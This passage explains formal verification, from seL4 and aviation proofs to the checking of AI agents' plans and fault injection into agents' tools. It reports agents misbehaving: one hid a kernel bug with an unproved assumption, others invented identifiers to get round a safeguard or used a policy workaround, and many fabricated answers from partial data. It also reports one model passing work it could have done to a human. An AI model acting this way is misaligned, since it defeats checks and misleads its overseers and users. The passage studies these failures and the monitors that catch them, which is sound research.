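{P} code {Q},

which means that if P is true beforehand and the code finishes, Q is true afterwards. For the fallback controller, both P and Q could be "the two units are not both commanding". The faulty restart does not satisfy this triple, because the primary may be commanding when the backup resumes its old role. A property that every operation preserves is an *invariant*, and finding suitable invariants is much of the work. In return, the proof can cover unlimited numbers of states and steps.

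The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. This rules out crashes and determines the result of every system call, including calls that fail. About 80% of the properties they proved were about preserving invariants. To keep the proof manageable, they ran the kernel on a single processor with interrupts mostly disabled.

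Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified code at 7,500 lines and the proof at 200,000 lines. The verification took about 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the compiled kernel matches the C code. This proof removed the need to trust the compiler.

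### Replacing tests in aviation

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C, allows proof to replace some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and engineers must justify every assumption. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs, including for software on the A380.

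A proof produces no test runs, so engineers cannot measure the structural coverage that DO-178C otherwise requires at the higher levels. Where proof replaces the tests, they must instead show that

- the proof fully covers each requirement,
- the requirements are complete, with a specified output for every input condition,
- data does not flow between parts of the program in unintended ways, and
- the program contains no dead code or other code that the requirements do not explain.

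The demand for completeness could expose a missing handler. If the valve's requirements cover a failed primary and a double failure but not a failed backup, the engineers should notice the gap. But somebody first has to think of the condition, as with tests based on requirements.

Engineers usually prove properties of source code, so they must also show that compilation preserves them. DO-333 still requires some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about the program cannot show that the hardware behaves as expected.

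### Proofs of 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's AI model, Claude, wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem. They started from *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that developers had already written to feed random data to their libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the procedure:

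1. Compile a library and its harness into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Automatically generate a formal statement that this program never crashes.
3. Have Claude write a proof, which the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, have it patch the library, then generate a new statement and prove that.

Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Each typically runs to about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details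 Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs cover 239 harnesses. They show that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Each program is single-threaded and runs with a fixed memory budget on a formal model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Some harnesses also check results, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, and the proofs cover these checks too. The proofs allow for every response that the modelled operating system can give, so they cover the error handling for any system call that the model lets fail, provided that the harness can reach it.

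That last condition is a serious restriction. Lim and colleagues illustrate it with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its code limits each read to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. With 64 bytes of data, a second 40-byte read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it, so a proof that the harness never crashes is correct even though the library still has the bug.

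Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls. They exclude illegal sequences with temporal logic formulas such as ¬*read* W *open*, which means that no read occurs before the data has been opened. They built harnesses for 29 of the libraries. On average, these include 89.3% of a library's functions, compared with 22.1% for the original harnesses. They have not proved the new harnesses crash-free, which would be considerably harder. A proof would need an invariant that holds after any number of calls, for example that the reading position never passes the end of the data.

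### What has become cheaper

Showing that a harness never crashes is a much weaker result than showing that a kernel always does what it should, so comparing a few weeks for 123 libraries with 20 person-years for seL4 would be misleading. A closer comparison with seL4 is xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it in 102 days with AI agents. If both had worked on it full time, that would be less than seven person-months.

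In some ways the xv6 proof goes further than the original seL4 proof, covering several processors running at once, the boot code, and file system recovery after a power failure at any moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 during the proof. They also proved that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a kernel that printed nothing would also satisfy it, but they ran the system and saw the output. They have not proved liveness, for example that every process keeps making progress.

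The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing abstractions, so people still had to do the difficult design work. Crash recovery took three attempts because the agents kept reasoning about individual bytes on disk until the researchers made them treat each group of changes as a single update. One agent missed a bug in the kernel, then changed the code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. A proof checker accepts such assumptions, so the project automatically lists those its main theorem depends on.

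Proofs written by AI agents can be very long. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), the proof for one 338-line function ran to 183,268 lines. For a human reviewer, the amount that has to be trusted matters more than the length of the proof. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues describe proofs about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that still need careful review.

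### When the model differs from the system

In the model of the fallback controller, a failed unit stops sending commands. A real unit might freeze while still sending its last command to the valve. The backup would then take over, and both units would command the valve at once, even though the safety property holds in the model.

Testing can reveal some of these differences. Howard and colleagues compare logs from the running software with their TLA+ model each time someone changes the code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor, then proved that their model could produce each observed result. Any result it could not produce would have exposed an error in the model. Such tests may still miss rare hardware behaviour, for the same reason that ordinary tests miss rare branches.

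Part of a program may also lie outside the proof. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a compression program, in the proof language Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) summarises the results of testing it with Claude's help. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, which is strong evidence that the proofs were worthwhile. The tests still found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

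### Hazards missing from the specification

Even a perfect model is of little use if the properties omit important requirements. A controller that stopped as soon as it was switched on would satisfy both properties of the valve system, and so would one whose backup takes command correctly but then opens the valve when it should close it.

An accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how a sensible safety rule can omit a hazard. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the Airbus A320 allowed it only when both main landing-gear legs carried weight. A Lufthansa A320 landed in rain and a shifting wind with its right wheels down first, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Poland's accident investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also found that the aircraft's design had limited the use of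 its braking systems. The system followed its rule correctly, so a proof that reverse thrust never engages without weight on both legs would have succeeded.

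## Checking AI-generated plans with contingency branches

AI agents often write a plan before they start calling tools. If the plan is in a formal language, software can check it before the agent changes anything, much as it checks recovery logic. This is especially useful for contingency branches. A program may run millions of times, so a fault in a rare branch has many chances to appear, but an agent may write a plan for one customer and use it once.

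### Steps as transitions

Planning researchers describe a situation as a set of facts, called a state. Each action has a *precondition*, which must hold before the action is possible, and *effects*, the facts that it adds or removes. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, write the result of taking action *a* in state *s* as

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ Eff⁺(*a*),

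where Eff⁻ contains the facts that the action removes and Eff⁺ the facts that it adds. Paying for a booking, for example, removes "unpaid" and adds "paid". If the precondition does not hold, γ is undefined. A simple plan solves its problem if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal.

A step in a plan is therefore a transition between states, like a restart in the valve model. A contingency becomes a branch with a *guard*, a condition that must be true before the plan can take that branch. Each software tool has a *contract*, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. This is the Hoare triple from program proofs, with a tool in place of the code.

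### The cost of preparing for everything

Planning researchers call a plan *strong* if it reaches its goal in a limited number of steps however its actions turn out. If a timeout is the only possible failure, the earlier quota function is a strong plan for obtaining a limit, because it can fall back on the saved copy and then on the default.

A *strong cyclic* plan may retry actions, as long as it can still reach the goal from every state it might enter. An example is a plan that queries a server until it responds. Whether the plan finishes depends on a fairness assumption, in this case that a server queried often enough eventually responds. If the server is permanently down, the plan runs forever.

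Strong plans can become enormous. With 20 successive yes-or-no contingencies, each of which changes everything that follows, a plan has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible outcomes. Reviewing one outcome per second would take a person about 12 days without a break.

The plan stays much smaller if its branches rejoin. In the quota function, all three ways of obtaining a limit lead to the same subtraction. If the branches rejoin after each of the 20 contingencies, the plan needs only 20 decision points, although it still has more than a million paths. When branches cannot rejoin, the planner usually has to leave out some contingencies and replan if one of them occurs.

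### A cancellation plan with a missing check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent calls any tools, then checks each call during execution. During setup, a language model turns a company's written policies and tool descriptions into formal rules and contracts, which people review and correct. For each task, a model writes a plan as a *guarded transition system*, a set of states joined by transitions, some of which can be taken only when a given condition holds.

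In their main example, a customer wants to cancel a flight reservation. A simplified policy allows this only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not yet taken any of the flights. The model proposes this plan:

| State | Guard | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | None | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | None | Calculate `hours` since booking | Decide |
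| Decide | `hours` ≤ 24 | None | Cancel |
| Decide | `hours` > 24 | None | Refused |
| Cancel | None | Cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" marks success, and "Refused" marks a safe stop. The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown, and neither does the airline's cancellation tool, so an agent that followed the plan could cancel a partly used ticket.

### Four checks before execution

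Soteria works out what must be true of the plan's variables on arrival in each state *s*, and writes this as Σ(*s*). It starts with the plan's inputs. At each transition it adds the guard and the postcondition of any tool that the plan calls. Where several transitions lead to the same state, it joins their conditions with "or", much as a symbolic execution tool merges paths. It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check four things:

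| Check | What Dafny must prove | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Some values satisfy Σ(*s*) | No run can ever enter the state |
| Guard feasibility | Σ(*s*) implies *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ, where these are the guards on the ways out | The plan can get stuck |
| Tool contracts | Σ(*s*) and the guard together imply the tool's precondition | The plan may give a tool invalid inputs |
| Policy compliance | Every policy rule holds at the end of every run | Some run breaks a rule |

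The cancellation plan passes the first two checks because both outcomes of "Decide" are possible and every number is either at most 24 or more than 24.

Policy rules often concern the order of calls, so the verifier keeps a record of each relevant call, with its position, inputs and result. The rule about flown tickets becomes

∀*c* ∃*d*: *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *d*.result = true.

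Before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have confirmed that the customer had not flown. The record for the path to "Done" contains a cancellation but no such check. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria sends the model an explanation so that it can repair the plan. The model gets up to eight retries.

The model has to add a call to the missing check and a branch that leads to "Refused" when the customer has flown. Without the branch, the plan would cancel the reservation even if the check returned false. The rule requires the branch because *d*.result must be true.

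The verifier also tracks where values come from. One rule requires a refund's amount to depend on an earlier look-up of the reservation, so a plan with a made-up amount would fail.

### A gap at exactly 24 hours

Suppose the model repairs the plan but changes the guards in "Decide" to `hours` < 24 and `hours` > 24. A booking made exactly 24 hours ago satisfies neither guard, so the plan cannot continue.

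Guard feasibility catches this. Dafny would have to prove that

Σ(Decide) ⇒ (`hours` < 24 ∨ `hours` > 24),

but `hours` = 24 is a counterexample. The other checks all pass. A run can still reach every state, the tools receive valid inputs, and a plan that stops halfway has not broken any policy rule.

Ordinary tests could miss the gap, since tests at 10 and 30 hours satisfy MC/DC for both guards. If the tool rounds down to whole hours, the gap would widen, and the plan would get stuck on any booking between 24 and 25 hours old.

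### Branches that the contracts rule out

The reachability check can reject a plan because it includes a precaution. Suppose the model adds a branch after "Cancel" that hands the customer to a human if the reservation is still active. In He and colleagues' example, the cancellation tool's contract specifies that the reservation will have been cancelled. Under that contract, the new branch can never run, so Soteria would reject the plan for containing a dead branch.

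If the tool violated its contract during execution, Soteria would abort the task, because its entire proof depends on the contract being true. If the call itself failed, for instance because of a network timeout, the agent would receive the error and could try again. The proof doesn't cover those retries, since Soteria rejects plans that contain loops.

The verified contingencies are therefore those that working tools can report, such as an old booking or a used ticket. An engineer who wants a verified branch for a failed cancellation would first have to add that failure to the tool's contract.

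### Checking each call

An agent can depart from a verified plan, so Soteria compares each proposed call with the rules and the record of earlier calls. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown tickets, Soteria blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can then run that check and try again.

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions can leave it with no way to complete its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with two small open-weight models. A safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked an action, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get around the block.

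Soteria tries to avoid this by showing the agent the remaining steps of its plan, with branches removed as their guards are settled. The agent may depart from the plan if it breaks no rule. For example, if a customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, the agent can look it up. In a stricter mode, Soteria would block that harmless look-up because it allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

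Blocking a single call cannot enforce rules that require a later action. One such rule in the evaluation requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier checks that every successful path in the plan includes this step, and the runtime check looks for required actions that are still missing at the end of the task.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks simulate customer conversations, and the tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tool-using jobs, involve files, documents and the command line. No run with Soteria violated the formal rules. Without it, even the best combination of model and safeguard had violations in 7% of tasks.

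The strongest of the four models was Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were:

| Tasks | Number | Completed without safeguards | Completed without safeguards or violations | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The large improvement on retail tasks came mostly from getting the model to act. Without a plan, it often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the share of tasks completed but increased the share completed within the rules.

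He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table gives *conformance*, the share of tasks without a violation:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| With verification | 80% | 56% |
| With reusable sub-plans as well | 80% | 58% |
| With the runtime check as well | 100% | 100% |

On 50 tasks, verification alone made three more conform for one model and one more for the other. Blocking at runtime accounted for the rest of the improvement. The agents were free to ignore their plans, and Soteria sometimes had to use a plan it had only partly verified.

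The experiment did not test the runtime check without verification, so it is hard to tell how much verification adds once bad calls are blocked. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules but does not plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, and with only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without violations and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage in conformance was clearer, at 100% compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

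Reusable *sub-plans* made verification much easier. A sub-plan covers a standard procedure, such as issuing a refund, and has its own contract. Once Soteria has verified it, a larger plan can call it like a tool without the verifier having to check its internal steps again. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed every check within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The median plan shrank from 11 states to eight. Most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which the model could fix more easily than policy violations.

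### What perfect conformance means

Soteria's perfect score is not very surprising, because the runtime check blocks any call that would break a rule, and the evaluation counts violations of the same rules. For a rule that forbids a call, a score below 100% would mean the software had a bug. The agent can fail only on rules that require a later action.

The score therefore depends on how well the 98 formal rules capture the policies. Writing them took a few hours for each group of tasks, and people went through the policies clause by clause. He and colleagues still corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the first set of rules contained mistakes even after people had reviewed it. A company that adopted the method would probably make similar mistakes and might not audit its results as carefully.

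The published rules are still open to doubt. In a fuller version of the cancellation plan, travel insurance is grounds for cancelling only if the customer's reason is illness or bad weather, but the corresponding formal rule requires only that the customer has insurance. An agent would therefore conform to the rule even if it cancelled an insured booking because the customer had changed their mind.

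In another case, an agent without safeguards upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe this as a workaround the policy does not permit. But the cancellation would satisfy the two formal rules on cancellation if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer had not flown.

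A plan that refused every request would also satisfy the cancellation rules vacuously, as some temporal properties are satisfied. The benchmarks' own measures of task completion guard against this independently of Soteria's rules. The gains on airline and retail tasks are therefore better evidence that the plans are useful than the perfect conformance score.

### Plans translated from English

Soteria's planner has to write in a formal language from the start. A model can instead plan in English and have the plan translated afterwards. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each plan into states and transitions for the model checker NuSMV. The model also wrote the goal as a temporal property, F(goal), and NuSMV checked whether the plan achieved the goal.

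They tested this on plans from the benchmark PlanBench, where the right answers are known, and also asked the same models to judge the plans directly:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 80.37% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 99.59% | 0% |

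The accuracy figures leave out plans for which the checker gave no usable result. If those count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to about 89%. Asking GPT-5 directly was quicker and more accurate on these plans.

NuSMV's guarantee applies to the translation rather than to the plan itself, which weakens the case for model checking. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. This could happen, for example, if the translation skips a step whose precondition fails. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step would then appear to work.

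Older models were especially poor at translating planning problems into a formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Today's models are much stronger, but valid syntax still doesn't show that a translation is right.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, built on GPT-4, that extracts rules from a request, turns them into temporal logic, and translates them back into English for the user to confirm. The model checker PRISM then checks the plan and reports any broken rules. The planner gets three attempts before the system asks the user to adjust the rules.

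In one scenario, a counsellor must escort three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. If the planner keeps failing, the counsellor can use a slider to make a rule less strict, which makes the system less likely to check it. This suits a family schedule, but it means a plan can count as valid even if it breaks a rule the user stated.

A user who confirms the English version of a formula may not catch a bad translation. VeriPlan's published template for a dinner party at 6 pm on Wednesday uses the operator F ("eventually") for the party. Even on the most natural reading, the formula requires only that the party take place at that time or later, so a plan with the party on Thursday would pass. If the system translated the formula back as "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm", the user would have no reason to object.

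Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, who gave it better ratings for usefulness, satisfaction and plan quality. Those ratings measure users' impressions, not how many plans were correct. According to He and colleagues, VeriPlan's plans are simple sequences without branches. The checker can find a broken rule in such a plan, but the plan has no contingencies to check.

### One program for every instance

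Stein and colleagues prove that a plan-writing program always produces a correct plan, instead of checking its plans one at a time. They work with standard planning domains, each with fixed kinds of action but any number of objects. In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. Because he cannot go back, the program has to make him pick up every spanner as he passes.

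GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the planning program and its proof in Lean. In outline, the theorem is

∀*s*, *g*: Valid(*s*, *g*) ⇒ the program's plan can run from *s* and achieves *g*.

Here *s* is a starting state, *g* is a goal, and Valid means that *s* and *g* satisfy constraints written by a person. In Spanner, for example, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, all the nuts must start loose, and the path must contain no loops.

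The method succeeded in 12 of 13 domains and took between 9 and 54 minutes for each. In seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and revised it when Lean reported errors. In the other five, it first sketched the proof as a series of smaller claims and then proved them separately. It found no proof for Transport, although its program solved all the easy and medium test problems. The researchers supplied strategies from earlier work and corrected them where necessary, so the model did not have to invent its own.

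To prevent cheating, the researchers checked that the original theorem was intact and that the proof relied only on Lean's standard assumptions. They also rebuilt the finished code from scratch and ran a separate checker on it.

This guarantee is much broader than Soteria's because it covers infinitely many problems and includes reaching the goal. But it assumes that every action has exactly the stated effect. The program's branches handle differences between problems, such as the number of nuts, but not surprises during execution. If there are exactly as many spanners as nuts and one spanner breaks early, the man will be one short at the gate. The proof would still be correct because the domain does not include broken spanners.

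### Limits of scale

According to Dantas and colleagues, the verified agent systems in their survey handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Software engineering tasks can require more than 100 actions, and autonomous research more than 500. Longer plans run into the same exponential growth as the example with 20 contingencies.

Fixed workflows are easier to check. The survey reports that AgentProof, which checks diagrams of how agents and tools connect, can process 5,000 nodes in under a second and found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows. AgentProof is this fast because the diagram is complete before the agent starts and the tool does not track all the data that might pass through the workflow. Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete diagram to check.

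Dantas and colleagues suggest verifying only the risky parts of a long plan, or preparing verified templates that an agent can fill in. Soteria's sub-plans are close to these templates. However, the survey does not include Soteria, and Soteria's plans are well within the range the survey describes.

### Replanning during execution

Agents often have to change a plan after they have started. In Soteria's customer conversations, the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. This helps explain why the airline tasks cost about $0.80 each with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $0.32 without safeguards. Some guarantees carry over to the new plan, while others have to be established again:

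| Guarantee | After a change of plan |
|---|---|
| Policy rules and tool contracts | They still apply if the policies and tools are the same |
| Proof of a reusable sub-plan | It still holds, but the new plan must meet the sub-plan's precondition |
| Runtime check on each call | It still works, because it uses the record of the whole task |
| Soteria's four checks on the main plan | The verifier must repeat them for the new plan |
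| Model checking of an English plan | The model must translate the new plan, and the checker must check it |
| Proof of a planning program | It covers the new plan only if the current state satisfies the original constraints |

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the man in the Spanner domain has already tightened one nut, the current state violates the constraint that all nuts start loose. The program might still produce a good plan from there, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

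Replanning can also cause unfinished duties to be lost. As He and colleagues describe it, Soteria's verifier begins each proof with an empty record of calls. Suppose an agent writes a file and then replans before reading it back. Unless someone copies the earlier calls into the new proof, the verifier will not detect that the agent still has to read the file. The runtime check would catch the omission, but only at the end of the task.

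Facts can also go out of date. Suppose the agent finds that a booking is 23 hours and 50 minutes old, and the customer takes 20 minutes to decide whether to cancel. The booking no longer qualifies by age. But Soteria's published rule requires only that some earlier calculation for the same booking gave 24 hours or less, so the runtime check would still allow the cancellation. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a new calculation immediately before the cancellation.

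## Injecting tool failures into AI agents

Testers can make an AI agent's tools fail just as they force errors in conventional software, but the agent may have no fixed error handler. When a tool fails, the error message usually goes into the conversation, and the language model generates the next step. That step may be a retry, a call to another tool, a report of the problem or a made-up answer, and it may differ the next time the same failure occurs. Fault injection still finds defects in such a system, but a passed test is weaker evidence that the agent will handle the failure correctly again than it would be for an ordinary error handler.

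### Changing one tool response

Suppose an agent has to read a sales file and report the total revenue, which is $48,750. A tester proceeds like this:

1. Run the agent with working tools to check that it can do the task.
2. Start again with the same files, tools and instructions.
3. Intercept one tool call and return a fault in place of the normal response.
4. Let the agent continue until it gives a final answer.
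5. Compare that answer, and any changes the agent made, with the known truth.

Four common faults call for different responses:

| Fault | What the agent receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message after a delay | Retry, then report the problem if it continues |
| Refusal | "Permission denied" | Use another permitted source or report the problem |
| Partial data | Half of the rows, with no error | Notice that rows are missing |
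| Stale data | An old figure, with no error | Check the date |

The sales example comes from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026). When the file reader returned only half of the rows, the agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows".

### Thirty tasks and nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents eight tools that worked with real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and an alternative route to it. Three of the nine injected faults (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) were temporary, so a retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six, including refusals and partial data, recurred on every retry.

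The researchers ran each task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs across four agents. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the truth. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
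|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so the recovery rate alone would be a poor guide to which agent is safer. The recovery rates also include tasks that an agent might have failed even with working tools, so they do not measure the effect of the faults alone.

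The type of fault made a large difference too:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Agents rarely recovered from a denied permission, partly because the test stopped them from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's recovery rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. A recovery may not count as a success if the file's owner had restricted access deliberately. In that case, it would have been better for the agent to report that it had failed.

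### Why partial data leads to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues intercepted the same call in each of 27 tasks and changed only what it returned, to separate the effect of a fault's content from the effect of its location. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a refusal.

A refusal can't be mistaken for an answer, but half of a sales file looks like a complete file, and an agent can add up its rows without encountering an error. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. More retries probably wouldn't have helped, since the tool would have returned the same bad data. The agent needed other evidence, such as an independent count of the rows.

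Telling agents never to invent a value cut fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction is little help to an agent that has already treated half the file as complete. Written reasoning seemed to help, because fabrication with partial data rose to 52% when the researchers made the agents act without it.

### Adding a monitor

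Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once a tool has reported an error, the monitor reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's values appear in the tools' output and recalculates totals. The monitor may then check that the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

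The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for all four agents, although Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave fewer correct answers. Some of the improvement may come simply from a stronger model giving advice during the task.

With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no tool had reported an error. Recalculating the total in the sales example would not have exposed the mistake either, because $32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

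### Retries and stale data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that helps developers check whether a fix for such a failure works. It records an agent's run with working tools, then replays the recorded responses with one changed. The developer can add a fix and rerun the agent with exactly the same fault.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and two set-ups of Gemini 2.5 Flash were each tested on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. The five configurations passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. All of them did worst on faults that returned bad data without an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five presented it as current, even though the tool's response included the year.

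For Llama, the weakest model, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from three to all ten. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the injected fault affected only one call, so the retry reached a working tool. Retries also fixed all ten permission errors, which would be unusual in practice. The number of stale data scenarios passed fell from four to three. Stale data produces no error to trigger a retry, so Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps instead.

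### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have missed the fault, or noticed it and failed to work around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and recovery separately in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. The six models were reasoning and standard versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one.

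Agents treated the tool's response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so some apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered about equally often.

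Kraishan counted a recovery if the files and databases ended up in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The rate with wrong values was 60.4%, but they can still cause failures that this measure misses, such as an agent telling a user the wrong balance without changing the database.

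### Larger and newer models

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested whether a larger model tolerates tool faults better. Their tool, MCP-Injector, intercepts calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They analysed 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects to choose a realistic mix of faults. About 91% of the resulting faults were permanent.

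They compared gpt-oss-20B with gpt-oss-120B in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 included the realistic faults, which reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score (*p* = 0.96). This is weak evidence about whether more capable models tolerate faults better, because the confidence interval was too wide to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction and the two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13). The faults did not include truncated data, which caused the most fabrication in the study by Kaynar and colleagues.

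*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 20% chance of faults in tool calls, authentication and other services. Most kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. The paper's examples of such faults include timeouts and error responses, which are easier to recognise than plausible wrong data.

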